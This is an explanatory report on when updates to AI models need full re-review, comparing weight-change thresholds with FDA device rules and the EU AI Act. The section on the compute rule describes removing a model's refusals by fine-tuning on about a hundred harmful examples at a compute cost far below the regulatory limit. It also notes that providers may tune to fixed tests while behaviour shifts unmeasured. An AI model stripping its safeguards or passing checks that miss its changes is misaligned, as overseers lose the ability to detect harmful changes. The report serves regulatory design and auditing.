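# Expedited Review of Minor AI Model Updates and the Use of Weight-Change Thresholds

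## What is expedited review of a model update, and why measure the weights?

Expedited review is a shorter approval process for updates to an AI model that has already passed a full review. The full review takes place before the model's first release, and a regulator, a platform or the developer itself may carry it out. Developers then keep updating the model to correct errors, add skills, tighten its refusals or make it cheaper to run. Repeating the full review after every update would be slow and expensive, so a review scheme needs a trigger, a condition under which an update must go through full review again. Updates that don't meet this condition get expedited review.

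A weight-change threshold is one possible way to decide which updates need a full review. The reviewer measures how much the updated model's weights (the numbers inside it) have changed from an earlier version, called the reference version, and requires a full review only if the change exceeds a set limit.

### Weights, and the updates that change them

A language model converts text into numbers and combines them, layer by layer, with its own stored numbers to calculate a probability for each possible next word or piece of a word. The stored numbers are called weights, or parameters, and a large model has many billions of them. The model's architecture fixes how the numbers combine, and the weights determine everything else about how it responds to a given input. Training sets the weights automatically, by repeatedly adjusting each one in the direction that slightly improves the model's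 output on the training examples.

Fine-tuning is further training of an existing model on new data or feedback. Pacchiardi, Burden and colleagues (2025) describe its main forms in *A Framework to Categorise Modified General-Purpose AI Models as New Models*, a study for the European Commission's research centre. Supervised fine-tuning gives the model example answers to imitate. Reinforcement learning rewards some outputs over others, often according to human ratings. Distillation trains a weaker "student" model to reproduce what a stronger "teacher" does. Any of these can adjust every weight in the model or only a small share of them. Low-rank adaptation (LoRA), a popular way to save computing resources, leaves the original weights unchanged and trains small extra matrices in selected layers. Other methods insert small new modules, called adapters, between the existing parts of the model.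 Compression also alters the weights. Pruning deletes some of them, and quantisation stores them at lower numerical precision.

Adapters make weight change harder to measure because they change a model's answers without changing its original weights. With LoRA, an engineer can merge the extra matrices into the original weights and compare the result with the reference version. This doesn't work for adapters that insert new modules, because those modules have no counterpart in the reference version.

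Many updates don't change the weights. A developer can rewrite the system prompt (standing instructions given to the model before the user's text), connect the model to a search engine, or replace the filter that blocks dangerous requests. *Silent Updates* (Abraham and Bucknall, 2026) calls these system-layer changes and includes several less visible ones, such as changes to the routing rules that determine which model answers a request. It points out that governance frameworks focus on the model, while many changes after release are made to the system around it.

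| Update | What the developer changes | Do the model's weights change? |
|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning, including reinforcement learning and distillation | Some or all of the trained numbers | Yes |
| Added adapter | New trained numbers beside the originals | The originals do not; the model as run gains new ones |
| Pruning or quantisation | Deletes weights or rounds them | Yes |
| New system prompt | Standing instructions | No |
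| New tools or data sources | What the model can look up or operate | No |
| Changed safety filter | A separate program that screens inputs or outputs | No, though the filter may have weights of its own |

For the last three rows, a weight measure is exactly zero, however much the product's behaviour changes. Even an unmodified model's behaviour can vary a little. In *Where Did the Update Go?*, Usama and Qadir (2026) changed only which requests an unmodified model processed together, and the substance of 11–21% of its open-ended chat replies changed because grouping affects how the arithmetic is rounded.

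### The developer's own updates and other people's

The EU's rules depend on who makes the change. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) treat everything the original provider does to a model after the main training run starts as part of that model's life, so a fine-tuned version from the same company is still the same model. The company must keep its documentation current and, for the most capable class of models, keep assessing the risks.

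A third party who modifies the model may take on a provider's duties. According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, this happens only if the modification used more than one-third of the compute (amount of calculation) used to train the original model, and the duties cover only the modification. A parallel rule applies to "high-risk" systems under the EU's AI Act, such as those used in medical devices or hiring. *One Checkpoint, Many Runs* (2026) notes that a third party who substantially modifies such a system becomes its provider.

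The two groups also differ in what they can measure. The original developer has both the old and new weights, as does an outsider who has downloaded an openly released model and retrained it. A customer who fine-tunes a closed model through the developer's online service usually has neither, so could not compute a weight change even if a rule required it.

### From full review to an internal record

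The most demanding of the shorter routes is a reduced assessment, which repeats part of the original work. *A Practical SAFE-AI Framework for Small and Medium-Sized Enterprises* (Nemteanu, Mancebo and colleagues, 2025) proposes this for small companies that build medical AI. It advises them to treat any modification as a new iteration of the model, however routine it looks, but to rerun the metrics chosen during initial development rather than rebuild the whole evaluation. This saves work because much of an evaluation does not depend on the model. As *When benchmark inferences do not compose* (2026) explains, task definitions, reference standards and scoring procedures often carry over, while claims about the model's outputs need new evidence once the model has changed materially. According to *When evaluation becomes intervention in clinical AI* (2026), a 2026 discussion paper on generative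 AI devices from the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which regulates medical devices, similarly suggests re-benchmarking modified devices.

Notice is a lighter requirement, under which the developer or operator announces and explains the change without repeating the assessment. In *Administrative Law's Fourth Settlement*, Caputo (2026) recommends a version of this for US government agencies that use AI in decisions such as disability benefits. After a material change to the model, the agency would update its technical file, give notice and explain the expected impact. This is less demanding than the public consultation US law requires for a new rule, but Caputo would still require consultation if the change in effect rewrites the rule.

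The lightest option is an internal record. Caputo's technical file includes a change log that lists each retraining and new data source, with the reasons for it, so that courts and auditors can later trace how the current system came about. Nobody outside the agency has to act when it adds an entry.

One scheme can combine several routes. Abraham and Bucknall would require full re-evaluation when an update shifts capabilities or refusals beyond a threshold, or introduces a new dangerous capability. They would require a documentation update when outputs drift measurably across a large set of prompts. If a surrounding component changes, such as the system prompt or a filter, they would require an entry in a disclosure log within a fixed period. Their thresholds are only illustrative.

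Regulators can also review planned changes in advance. The FDA can authorise a plan for future modifications along with a device, and retraining that follows the plan then needs no new submission.

### Two ways for a trigger to fail

A badly placed trigger for full review either delays harmless fixes for months or lets a harmful change pass through expedited review. Caputo warns that requiring the full process for every small adjustment would freeze the use of AI, but also that a change which significantly alters behaviour can amount to a new rule that nobody has scrutinised.

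Needless review takes up the developer's time and delays updates that fix faults, leaving users exposed to those faults for longer. A developer who expects a long wait may also save up fixes and release them together, which makes each update larger and harder to assess.

A harmful change can be hard to see in ordinary performance figures. Caputo imagines a benefits model that relied on applicants' work history but, after retraining, relies on medical evidence. The approval rate might not change, yet applicants would need different documents to make their case. Usama and Qadir measured something comparable when they fine-tuned a Qwen model on medical material and tested it on non-medical multiple-choice questions. Accuracy on those questions rose by 1.1 percentage points, but 9.9% of the answers changed, and 7.7% switched between right and wrong.

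Moving the limit reduces one kind of failure but increases the other. Suppose a developer ships 100 updates in a year, 5 of them harmful. A trigger that stops 4 of the 5 harmful updates and 19 of the 95 harmless ones produces 23 full reviews, 19 of them unnecessary, and still misses one harmful update. A stricter limit might stop that update, but it would also cause more unnecessary reviews. To reduce both failures, the scheme needs a measure that tracks harm more closely. The right limit also depends on how the model is used, because a missed change does far less damage in a chatbot that answers questions about opening hours than in a system that refuses benefits.

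### Five kinds of trigger

Triggers differ in what the reviewer looks at. Most of those in use or under discussion belong to one of five kinds:

- Intended purpose: full review if the update changes what the system is for.
- Training input: full review if the update used more than a set amount of compute or data.
- Weight change: full review if the weights have moved more than a set distance from the reference version.
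- Measured behaviour: full review if the old and new versions respond too differently to the same inputs.
- Elapsed time: full review after a set period, whatever has or has not changed.

A purpose trigger works even when the software hasn't changed, as when a hospital starts using a scheduling assistant to prioritise patients, but it misses a model that drifts while doing the same job. Developers can estimate training input before training starts and plan the review accordingly, whereas weight change and behaviour are known only afterwards. A time limit is crude, but it catches changes that build up slowly and that no single update would reveal.

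Measured behaviour comes closest to what a reviewer wants to know. In Usama and Qadir's version, the developer declares before training which inputs the update should affect, and publishes a digital fingerprint of that declaration so that nobody can change it later. After training, an auditor runs the old and updated models on real traffic and counts the decisions that changed outside the declared area. For ordinary narrow updates that taught a subject or a policy, only about 7–36% of the changed decisions fell inside the declared area, so a developer's statement of what an update is for is weak evidence of what it does.

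### The case for a weight threshold

Measuring weight change is attractive partly because the procedure is simple. A reviewer subtracts each number in the old weight file from the matching number in the new one, then condenses the differences into a single figure. If the figure is above the limit, the update goes to full review. Two reviewers using the same files and formula will get the same answer, and the developer can calculate it in advance. The European Commission gave a similar reason for using compute to define a general-purpose model. It said compute combines model size and quantity of training data into one number that providers can estimate fairly easily, though it is an imperfect proxy for what a model can do. Weight change is arguably a better measure than compute because it reflects the result of an update rather than the effort that went into it, and anyone with both files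 can check the figure without relying on the developer's accounts.

Measuring the weight change also takes little work, because it needs no test questions or graders and the model does not have to run. *Harmful SFT Leaves a Continuous Trace in LLM Checkpoint Updates* (2026) shows that this general kind of audit is practical. Its method looks for signs of harmful fine-tuning by comparing a model's weights with those of a trusted base version, without querying the model or seeing the training data. However, it scores the pattern of the change against known harmful and harmless examples, so its success is evidence that comparing weights takes little work, but not that a simple limit on distance is sound. Some behavioural tests also take little work. Usama and Qadir could certify well-contained updates using a few hundred to a few thousand unlabelled inputs, but those certificates covered multiple-choice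 decisions, and no update could be certified for open-ended chat. Broadly testing what a model can do and what it will refuse takes far more work.

The most interesting argument for a weight threshold is that it avoids a dispute about which behaviours count. The Commission concluded that a precise list of the capabilities that make a model general-purpose was not feasible. Pacchiardi and colleagues describe the same difficulty with updates. A model can keep the same level of skill in every broad area and still answer many individual questions differently, and they consider it a normative choice whether to call that a changed model. Abraham and Bucknall also warn that providers may optimise for a fixed set of tests while the model changes in ways they don't measure. A weight measure covers the whole model and favours no subject. Someone must still choose the limit, though, which reopens part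 of the dispute, because a limit is reasonable only if weight changes below it are tolerable in practice.

To measure how much the weights have changed, a reviewer needs access to them and must know which version passed the last review. Outsiders usually have neither the access nor this knowledge. Abraham and Bucknall examined nine companies that sell access to their own models and found none that lets an external party confirm that the model now in service is the one described in its safety evaluation. The company itself, or a regulator or auditor with access to the weights, would therefore have to apply a weight threshold.

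No regulator appears to have adopted a weight-change threshold. The nearest rule in force is the Commission's one-third test for outside modifiers, which measures training compute and comes from guidelines that are not legally binding. Pacchiardi and colleagues list the size of an update and the number of parameters changed among the quick proxies a regulator might use for behavioural change. They propose no limit, because experiments would first have to show that the proxy predicts changes in the model's behaviour for each common method of modification.

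## How do medical device regulators decide which updates need a new review?

Medical device regulators were deciding which product changes need a new review long before AI became common in medicine. The FDA issued its first guidance on the question in 1997. Most of the devices it reviews reach the US market through a 510(k), a submission in which the manufacturer shows that its device is "substantially equivalent" to one already on sale. The highest-risk devices go through premarket approval (PMA) instead, and new kinds of device that have no equivalent go through De Novo classification.

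US regulations require a new 510(k) for any change to a cleared device that could significantly affect its safety or effectiveness, and for any major change in its intended use. The manufacturer applies this test itself. If it decides an update doesn't need a new 510(k), it records its reasons and releases the update. FDA inspectors can later ask to see the records.

### The FDA's questions about a software change

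The FDA's *Deciding When to Submit a 510(k) for a Software Change* (2017), which the FDA still lists as final guidance, breaks this test into questions that the manufacturer answers in order:

1. Does the change only strengthen cybersecurity, with no other effect on the device? If so, the manufacturer just documents it.
2. Does the change only bring the device back to the specification that the FDA last cleared? If so, the manufacturer again just documents it. Many bug fixes end here.
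3. Does the change create or alter a risk of serious harm that the cleared device doesn't already control? Serious harm means death, permanent impairment or an injury that needs professional treatment. If so, the change probably needs a new 510(k).
4. Does the change add or alter a safeguard that is necessary to prevent such harm? If so, it probably needs a new 510(k).
5. Could the change significantly affect how well the device does its clinical job? If so, it probably needs a new 510(k). If not, the manufacturer usually just documents it.

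Similar edits can differ in whether they need a new review. In one of the FDA's hypothetical examples, a surgical robot stops moving when its two sets of position sensors disagree by more than a set amount. The manufacturer wants fewer false stops and considers two edits, each of which may alter only a few numbers in the software. Widening the limit on how far the instrument can travel after a fault loosens a safeguard, so it requires a new 510(k) even if the manufacturer's own analysis finds the wider limit safe. Calculating the movement more accurately while keeping the old limit leaves the safeguard intact, so that edit doesn't require a new 510(k) for that reason.

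In another pair of examples, making a laboratory analyser 20% faster by shortening a chemical reaction needs a new 510(k), because the shorter reaction could change patients' results. But making it 5% faster by moving samples into place sooner doesn't need one. The size of the speedup doesn't determine whether a new 510(k) is needed, since moving samples sooner would leave the chemistry unchanged even if it made the analyser 20% faster.

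A manufacturer must submit a 510(k) if its risk assessment finds that a change could significantly affect a device's safety or effectiveness, even when every routine test goes well. If it decides not to file and testing then produces unexpected results, it may have to reconsider. The rule covers improvements as well as deterioration, so a manufacturer that sets out to make a device significantly safer will probably need a new 510(k).

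### Several changes since the last clearance

A manufacturer may release many updates without filing for a new review, but the FDA expects it to compare each new version with the last one the agency cleared, not with the version just before it. Suppose a device had a sensitivity of 94% at clearance (it caught 94 of every 100 cases of a disease), and three updates each lowered that by one percentage point. When assessing the third update, the manufacturer must judge the full drop from 94% to 91%. It has to file if that combined effect could be significant, even if the third update's own effect is minor.

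When a manufacturer makes several changes at once, it should assess them separately and together. Once a change requires a 510(k), the submission should also describe the earlier changes that didn't require one, in as much detail as the original filing. This lets the FDA see how the changes have accumulated. However, each newly cleared version becomes the reference for later changes, so change can still accumulate from one clearance to the next.

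### From a 2019 proposal to the change control plan

This system is awkward for machine learning. Manufacturers usually retrain a diagnostic model to change its performance, so much of their retraining would need a new 510(k). In April 2019 the FDA suggested an alternative in a discussion paper, *Proposed Regulatory Framework for Modifications to Artificial Intelligence/Machine Learning (AI/ML)-Based Software*. The FDA can now authorise a plan for future changes along with a device, an idea that originated in this paper.

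The first part of the proposed plan described what the manufacturer wanted the algorithm to become, and the second described how the manufacturer would make those changes safely. The FDA called the first part a "region of potential changes" around the original device, bounded by the device's performance, inputs and intended use. The FDA didn't propose measuring how much the algorithm's internal numbers had changed.

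The 2019 proposal would have allowed more than the FDA eventually accepted. Under it, a plan might have covered changing software that spots early signs of a disease into software that helps diagnose the same disease definitively, or extending a device to a new group of patients. A plan could not have covered changing software that tracks how scars heal into software that diagnoses melanoma, because the risk to patients would be far greater.

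The FDA warned that it might need new legal powers to carry out the proposal in full. Congress granted them in December 2022 through a law that lets manufacturers make changes without a new submission if the changes follow a plan that the FDA has approved or cleared. The FDA published draft guidance in April 2023. The final version, *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2024), came out in December 2024, and the FDA reissued it in August 2025 with the same basic structure. Before the final guidance came out, the FDA had already used its new powers to authorise plans through all three routes to market, Healthcare Dive reported.

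### What goes into a plan

A predetermined change control plan (PCCP) has three parts. The first, the description of modifications, lists each planned change and the performance the device should reach afterwards. Suitable changes include retraining on more data of the same kind, accepting images from a different brand of scanner, and improving results for a subgroup of the patients the device already serves. The manufacturer also states whether the software will update itself and whether every hospital will get the same version.

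The modification protocol explains how the manufacturer will make and test each change, from data collection and retraining to evaluation and release. The manufacturer must keep its test data away from the people developing the model. If it plans to reuse test data, it should explain how it will stop developers from learning enough about the data to tailor the model to them. The manufacturer sets the acceptance criteria in advance and compares each new version with both the original device and the latest modified version.

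In the impact assessment, the manufacturer weighs the benefits and risks of each change and explains how the planned tests will control the risks. It also describes how the changes would affect one another and what would happen if it made all of them. A reviewer can therefore consider the combined effect before the first update exists, although only as a prediction.

### What a plan can't cover, and what happens when an update fails

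A PCCP must keep the device within its intended use. It should generally also keep the device within its "indications for use", the conditions and patients it is meant for, although the FDA may accept a narrow change such as naming an additional compatible device. The agency recommends that a PCCP cover a limited number of specific changes that the manufacturer can test, so a general promise to keep improving the model would be too vague.

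For a PMA device, the FDA must also refuse the plan if the company's manufacturing doesn't meet the agency's quality rules. FDA Law Blog's *Small Change* (2025) raises the possibility that the FDA will reject plans from companies with a poor record on design controls, the procedures for making and checking changes to a device.

If an update fails its acceptance criteria and the manufacturer can't resolve the problem, the plan should require the manufacturer to record the failure and withhold the update. The manufacturer can repeat the test if it traces the failure to a cause unrelated to the plan. Otherwise, it needs a new submission to release that version. Mondaq's *FDA Issues Guidance on AI for Medical Devices*, a summary of the reissued guidance, also includes this requirement. Releasing the update anyway would generally break the law, and the FDA could seize the devices or seek a court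 order.

A manufacturer can also depart from its plan without failing a test. In one FDA example, a company retrains software that recommends ventilator settings, as its plan allows, but has to judge the results against a different reference standard (the method for establishing the right answer) from the one in the plan. The company needs a new submission even though the plan covered the retraining.

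### An example: retraining an X-ray classifier

One of the FDA's examples is software that flags chest X-rays in which a feeding tube may be misplaced, so that a radiologist looks at them sooner. The numbers below are invented. Suppose the cleared version has a sensitivity of 90%, meaning it flags 90 of every 100 misplaced tubes, and a specificity of 80%, meaning it leaves 80 of every 100 well-placed tubes unflagged.

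The manufacturer wants fewer false alarms. Under its plan, it can retrain the model on new X-rays if specificity rises to at least 85% and sensitivity stays above 85%. To account for chance, the whole 95% confidence interval for sensitivity must lie above 85%.

The company retrains the model and tests it on 1,000 X-rays of misplaced tubes that it has kept out of training. The new version flags 890 of them, or 89%, with a confidence interval from about 87% to 91%, so it meets its sensitivity target. If it also meets its specificity target, the FDA doesn't review it, and the company updates the labelling, tells users and files its records.

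The result depends heavily on the size of the test set. If the company had only 200 X-rays of misplaced tubes and the model flagged 178 of them, sensitivity would still be 89%, but the confidence interval would run from about 84% to 93%. The update would fail because the company had too little evidence that the updated model was good enough.

This works like a non-inferiority test with a margin of five percentage points. The FDA uses such a margin in its example of a hospital patient monitor and measures it from the original device, which prevents a slow decline. If each version only had to come within five points of the previous one, sensitivity could fall from 90% to 86%, then to 82%, and so on. Measuring from the original 90% keeps the floor at 85%, so the version at 82% would fail.

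The plan doesn't limit how much the weights can change. Retraining could alter every one of them, and the update would still pass if it met the two targets. But if the company used the same X-rays to teach the software to detect collapsed lungs, it would need a new submission, however accurate the detection was, because the plan doesn't cover that function.

### How often companies update their AI devices

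Before the FDA finalised its guidance on predetermined change control plans, companies rarely reported retraining the models in their devices. In *Regulating AI Adaptation*, Wu, Wu and colleagues (2024) examined 567 FDA authorisations of AI devices, the latest from July 2023. They counted authorisations as versions of the same device if they shared a manufacturer and product code and the later one cited the earlier device as its basis for comparison. Companies had updated 101 of the resulting 416 devices at least once, but reported retraining the model on new data for only six.

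The most common kind of update, which 55 devices received, gave the model a new or additional prediction task that the company could advertise. For example, software that found wrist fractures began to cover ankles and elbows. Wu and colleagues think that companies had a stronger financial reason to add features than to improve an existing model. They also point to the costs of new data, computing and regulation.

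The true number of retrained devices may well be higher than six. The researchers worked from public authorisation documents, so they couldn't count updates that manufacturers had only documented internally. Another 22 devices had model changes that the documents didn't explain, and some of those changes may have involved retraining.

Wu and colleagues also trained models to detect collapsed lungs on X-rays from one of three US hospitals, then fine-tuned them on 5,000 examples from another. They scored the models by AUC, a measure on which 1 is perfect and 0.5 is no better than guessing. Fine-tuning raised the score at the new hospital by 0.075 on average but lowered it at the original hospital by 0.176. A reviewer who tested only on the new hospital's X-rays would have approved updates that made the models much worse at the original one. One way to avoid this is to use different versions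 at different hospitals, which the FDA's plans can allow.

Few AI devices had a predetermined change control plan (PCCP) when the final guidance appeared. *Predetermined Change Control Plans* (Carvalho, Mascarenhas and colleagues, 2025) counted 1,016 AI devices that the FDA had authorised by the end of 2024, of which 15, about 1.5%, had a PCCP.

### Do plans save work or only move it?

A predetermined change control plan may just shift work to the first filing. The manufacturer has to specify the data, tests and acceptance criteria for updates it may never make, and the FDA has to review them before anyone knows how the device performs in everyday use. Mistakes are hard to correct, because changing an authorised plan generally takes another submission. So does adding a plan to a device already on sale, as officials confirmed in the FDA webinar *Final Guidance* (2025).

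The officials also stressed that plans are optional. A company that can't predict its updates can keep filing for them one at a time. Plans only cover changes that would otherwise need a submission, so a company that expects to retrain a model four times could replace four later submissions with one longer filing at the start. It would still have to test each update, but it wouldn't have to wait for the FDA.

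The potential saving is large for devices that change often. According to Carvalho and colleagues, the FDA had approved 1,678 devices of all kinds through the PMA route by the end of 2024, and manufacturers had submitted 53,315 supplements for changes to them, about 32 per device. Plans therefore look worthwhile for repeated, predictable retraining, but much less so for new functions. The low number of plans in 2024 is weak evidence of their value either way, because the final guidance was only weeks old at the end of that year.

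### The UK, Canada and the European Union

In 2023 the UK's Medicines and Healthcare products Regulatory Agency and Health Canada joined the FDA in publishing five guiding principles for predetermined change control plans (PCCPs) in devices that use machine learning.

The European Union also reviews devices before sale, in a process called conformity assessment, and an update may require a new assessment and certificate. The EU AI Act allows for changes that the manufacturer planned at the initial assessment, but Carvalho and colleagues find the European rules vaguer than the FDA's about which changes manufacturers can make without another assessment.

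### Where the size of a change matters

The FDA considers how much of a program has changed, but only as a warning sign. A complete rewrite of a device's core algorithm may need a new 510(k) even if the manufacturer claims the same performance and risks, because a rewrite can affect performance indirectly. Changing the company logo on every screen may touch many parts of the program, but it probably doesn't need a new 510(k) because it has no clinical effect.

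This concern with rewriting doesn't fit AI models well, because retraining can alter every weight in a model without changing a line of the code that runs it. Neither the 2017 software guidance nor the PCCP guidance limits how much the weights may change.

The PCCP guidance comes closest to a weight-change threshold in its questions about retraining. The FDA asks manufacturers which parts of the software they plan to modify, and gives "only a certain set of coefficients" as one possible answer. It also suggests setting boundaries for devices that update themselves. A manufacturer could propose a weight-change threshold as one of those boundaries, but would still have to show that the updated device met its performance criteria.

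## How do the EU AI Act and other AI laws define a significant change?

The EU's AI Act has separate rules for updates to high-risk AI systems and to general-purpose AI models. High-risk systems are those intended for certain sensitive purposes, such as hiring or law enforcement, and those that are part of regulated products such as medical devices. They need a new assessment after a "substantial modification", which the Act defines without any numbers. General-purpose models can do many kinds of task, and companies build other products on them. For these models, a numerical threshold of one-third of training compute applies to those who modify someone else's model.

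### The test for high-risk systems

Before releasing a high-risk system, its provider must show in a conformity assessment that it meets the Act's requirements on matters such as risk management, data quality, human oversight and accuracy. The Act's Article 3(23), which artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 96* quotes, defines a substantial modification as a change after release that the provider didn't foresee or plan for in the initial assessment, and that has at least one of two effects:

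- It affects the system's compliance with the Act's requirements.
- It changes the intended purpose for which the provider assessed the system.

Whether an update requires a new assessment depends partly on what the provider wrote in the initial one. Two companies could make the same update to identical systems, and only one might need a new assessment, because the other had planned for the update.

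It's unclear how much an update must do to "affect" compliance. The Act's preamble (European Commission, *Recital 128*) is broader than the definition and covers any change that "may affect" compliance. Its examples include a new operating system or software architecture, and a provider could change an operating system without altering any weights. The EU's older product rules point to a narrower reading. *Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act* (2026), a paper from the think tank Centre on Regulation in Europe (CERRE), traces the concept of substantial modification to those rules, under which a modification is substantial if it creates a new hazard or raises the level of risk. An update that only made a system more accurate wouldn't meet that condition, but it might still literally "affect" compliance.

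Article 43(4) adds an exemption for systems that continue to learn after release. According to the European Commission's *Article 43* page, changes to such a system are not substantial modifications if the provider determined them at the initial assessment and included them in the technical documentation. This resembles the FDA's predetermined change control plans. The preamble describes continued learning as automatic adaptation, so a vendor that retrains its model by hand once a year may not qualify. That vendor could still rely on the definition of a substantial modification, which excludes any change planned for in the initial assessment.

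### What a new assessment involves

A substantially modified system counts as a new system and needs a new conformity assessment, even if it stays with the organisation already using it. For recruitment systems and most other sensitive uses on the Act's list, the provider carries out the assessment itself. Some biometric systems need an outside assessor, and regulated products follow the procedures of their own sector. CERRE notes that under the EU's general product guidance, the provider doesn't have to repeat tests on aspects that the modification doesn't affect.

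The EU's full review can therefore be internal and reuse much of the earlier evidence. The provider of a recruitment system decides whether its own update is substantial and, if so, assesses the updated system. National authorities can check afterwards.

When a third party takes over as provider by substantially modifying a system, a 2026 amendment to the Act requires the original provider to supply technical documentation, explain known limitations and failure modes, and give technical access for testing. The original provider has no such duty if it clearly specified that customers must not turn its system into a high-risk one. CERRE points out that the Act doesn't appear to require the modifier to tell the original provider about the change.

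### CERRE's recruitment example

CERRE applies the test to a retailer that buys a system for screening job applications. The vendor has assessed the system only for ranking candidates for entry-level retail jobs. The retailer's HR department then uses it to evaluate existing staff for promotion, feeds it attendance records and performance reviews, and adds a feature that analyses candidates' videos. CERRE considers this likely to be a substantial modification, because the system has a new purpose and new functions, and uses data that nobody tested it on.

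CERRE then describes four smaller changes, and the answer is less clear for each of them.

**Wider use.** The retailer starts using the unchanged system for every job it advertises. The system's purpose is still to rank outside applicants, which suggests that the change is not substantial. However, the vendor assessed it for entry-level shop work, and ranking shop assistants well is weak evidence that it can rank accountants well. CERRE thinks a move from one use on the Act's list to another can be assumed to be substantial, but finds the law ambiguous when a company expands a single listed use.

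**Routine retraining.** The HR department regularly retrains the model on the latest 12 months of applications, which may slightly shift performance between demographic groups. Suppose the system shortlisted 80% of qualified women and 81% of qualified men before retraining, and 77% and 84% afterward. The average has barely changed, but the gap has grown from one percentage point to seven. The Act requires appropriate accuracy and measures against bias, but it doesn't set a maximum gap. If the initial assessment planned for the retraining and set a limit on the gap, the retailer can check the result against that limit. Otherwise it has to judge whether a seven-point gap affects compliance. A weight measure would detect the update but wouldn't show which group had gained.

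**Changed scoring weights.** The HR department changes how much each criterion counts in a candidate's score and lowers the cut-off for the shortlist. These scoring weights are settings in the vendor's interface, and the model's own weights stay the same. The effect can still be large. For example, giving more credit for unbroken employment would lower the ranking of parents returning from leave. The retailer could argue that the vendor foresaw such changes because it built the interface for making them. But the vendor may have expected customers to adjust the settings without testing the ones this retailer chose.

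**The vendor replaces the general-purpose model inside the system with a newer version**, which significantly affects the system's accuracy. CERRE's answer depends on whether the initial assessment anticipated the upgrade. A vendor could write that it will always use the latest model, but such a vague plan would offer applicants little protection, because the vendor can't have tested a model that didn't exist yet. A weight measure may not help either, because if the new model has a different architecture, its weights have no counterparts in the old one.

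In all four cases, much depends on how broadly the provider framed the initial assessment, which CERRE calls a strategic choice. A broad assessment takes more work but avoids some later assessments. A provider that assesses itself may also be tempted to describe future changes broadly without testing them. Even a well-planned update can disrupt other systems, as in CERRE's example of a hospital where updating one system affects others that use its scores.

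### Numerical limits and technological neutrality

CERRE would like the Commission to publish criteria for substantial modifications and lists of changes that do and don't qualify. The criteria would cover new functions that raise risk, and significant changes in performance or in properties such as bias and robustness. CERRE accepts that numerical thresholds, such as performance thresholds, could make the criteria more predictable "where feasible". But it says they shouldn't interfere with technological neutrality, the principle that a law should not favour one technical method over another.

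A weight-change threshold would have trouble meeting that condition, because it would count fine-tuning but not a new system prompt with the same effect on applicants. A limit on changes in performance would treat both alike.

CERRE also warns against reading "substantial modification" so broadly that companies stop improving their systems. Its project received support or input from members including Apple, Booking.com and Microsoft, which have a commercial interest in keeping routine updates out of the regime. CERRE says its research is independent, and the ambiguities in its recruitment example are real regardless of how one wants them resolved.

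In cybersecurity, the EU has tried an approach with no numerical threshold. Its Cyber Resilience Act defines substantial modification in almost the same way as the AI Act. According to CERRE, the Commission's draft guidance on that law takes into account whether a software update creates risks that the original assessment didn't anticipate, such as new ways to attack the product, and gives examples of updates that do and don't count as substantial modifications.

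It's also unclear when an update counts as released. Developers often test a new version on a random share of their users. CERRE observes that this could count as research on a future version or as deployment of a modified system, and deployment could require a new assessment if the system is high-risk. The Act exempts research before release, but not testing in real-world conditions. It provides a supervised route for such tests of high-risk systems, but not for tests of general-purpose models.

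### When the high-risk rules start to apply

Companies don't have to follow these rules yet. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed them in July 2026. They will apply from 2 December 2027 to the listed sensitive uses, including recruitment, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in regulated products. The amendments did not change the definition of substantial modification or the exemption for predetermined changes.

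Systems already on the market before those dates come under the Act only if they later undergo "significant changes in their designs". A recruitment system released in 2026 could stay outside the high-risk rules for years, until its first significant redesign made all of them apply at once. This gives its provider a reason to avoid large improvements or to describe them as small. It's also uncertain whether retraining changes a system's design. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 even if their designs don't change.

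The Act requires the Commission to issue guidelines on substantial modification. EOC's *Supporting the implementation of the AI Act with clear guidelines* lists them among the Commission's plans for 2026, and in mid-2026 CERRE still described them as forthcoming. They don't appear to have come out by early December, so providers have the Act's definition and preamble but no official examples.

### The one-third rule for general-purpose models

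The substantial modification test is hard to apply to general-purpose AI. As CERRE explains, a general-purpose system has no initial conformity assessment for a specific purpose, so there is nothing to compare an update with. A company that builds a CV filter on a general-purpose chatbot becomes the provider of a high-risk system because it has changed the purpose, even if it hasn't changed the model. The law firm Orrick's *Downstream Modification of GPAIMs* (2025) notes that the Act doesn't specify which changes to a model create a new one. The Commission tried to address this in its 2025 guidelines.

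Under those guidelines, an outsider becomes the provider of a modified model if the modification significantly changes the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk, according to *General-purpose AI models* by the law firm CMS. Systemic risk means the potential for large-scale harm from the most advanced models. An outsider would find it hard to judge whether a change is significant, so the Commission uses the modification's training compute as an indicator, with the limit at one-third of the compute used to train the original model. An outsider that doesn't know the original figure and can't estimate it uses a fallback limit that depends on whether the original model is in the systemic-risk class.

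| What the outsider knows | Limit on the modification, in operations |
|---|---|
| The original model took 3 × 10²⁵ operations to train | 10²⁵ |
| The compute is unknown, but the model is in the systemic-risk class | One-third of 10²⁵, or about 3.3 × 10²⁴ |
| The compute is unknown, and the model is not in that class | One-third of 10²³, or about 3.3 × 10²² |

Suppose a company fine-tunes the model in the first row using 10²¹ operations. This is one ten-thousandth of the limit, but it isn't a trivial amount of training. By a common rule of thumb, training takes about six operations per weight for each token (a word or piece of a word). If the model has 200 billion weights, 10²¹ operations would be enough to train it on more than 800 million tokens.

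An outsider that exceeds the limit still has fairly light duties. The European Commission expects it to document the changes and the new training data. If the original model has the most advanced capabilities, the outsider must also notify the Commission within two weeks of exceeding the limit, or of learning that it will.

### What a cheap fine-tune shows about the compute rule

The compute rule doesn't require access to the model's weights, so it works even when a customer fine-tunes a closed model through an online service. It also spares thousands of small businesses from duties designed for the companies that train the largest models.

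But the effect of fine-tuning depends on the training data as well as the amount of computation. Researchers have undone a model's trained refusals with about a hundred harmful examples. If each example is 500 tokens long and the model goes through the set five times, it trains on 250,000 tokens. For the same model with 200 billion weights, that takes about 3 × 10¹⁷ operations, or roughly one thirty-millionth of the limit. Removing the refusals could well increase systemic risk, which is part of the Commission's underlying test, but the compute indicator wouldn't detect it.

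Lowering the limit wouldn't solve this, because the Commission would have to set it so low to catch the harmful fine-tune that it would also cover almost every harmless one. The rule can also cover updates that make little difference, since a company could use a great deal of compute to train a model on more of the kind of text it has already seen and change the model very little. That mistake is less serious, because the company would mainly have some extra documentation to write.

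The European Commission says that a case-by-case assessment will always be necessary, so it could in principle treat a dangerous modification as significant even if it used little compute. But a company far below the compute limit has little reason to ask whether its modification is significant. The rule works reasonably well for deciding who takes on a provider's paperwork, but it is a poor way to judge whether an update is safe.

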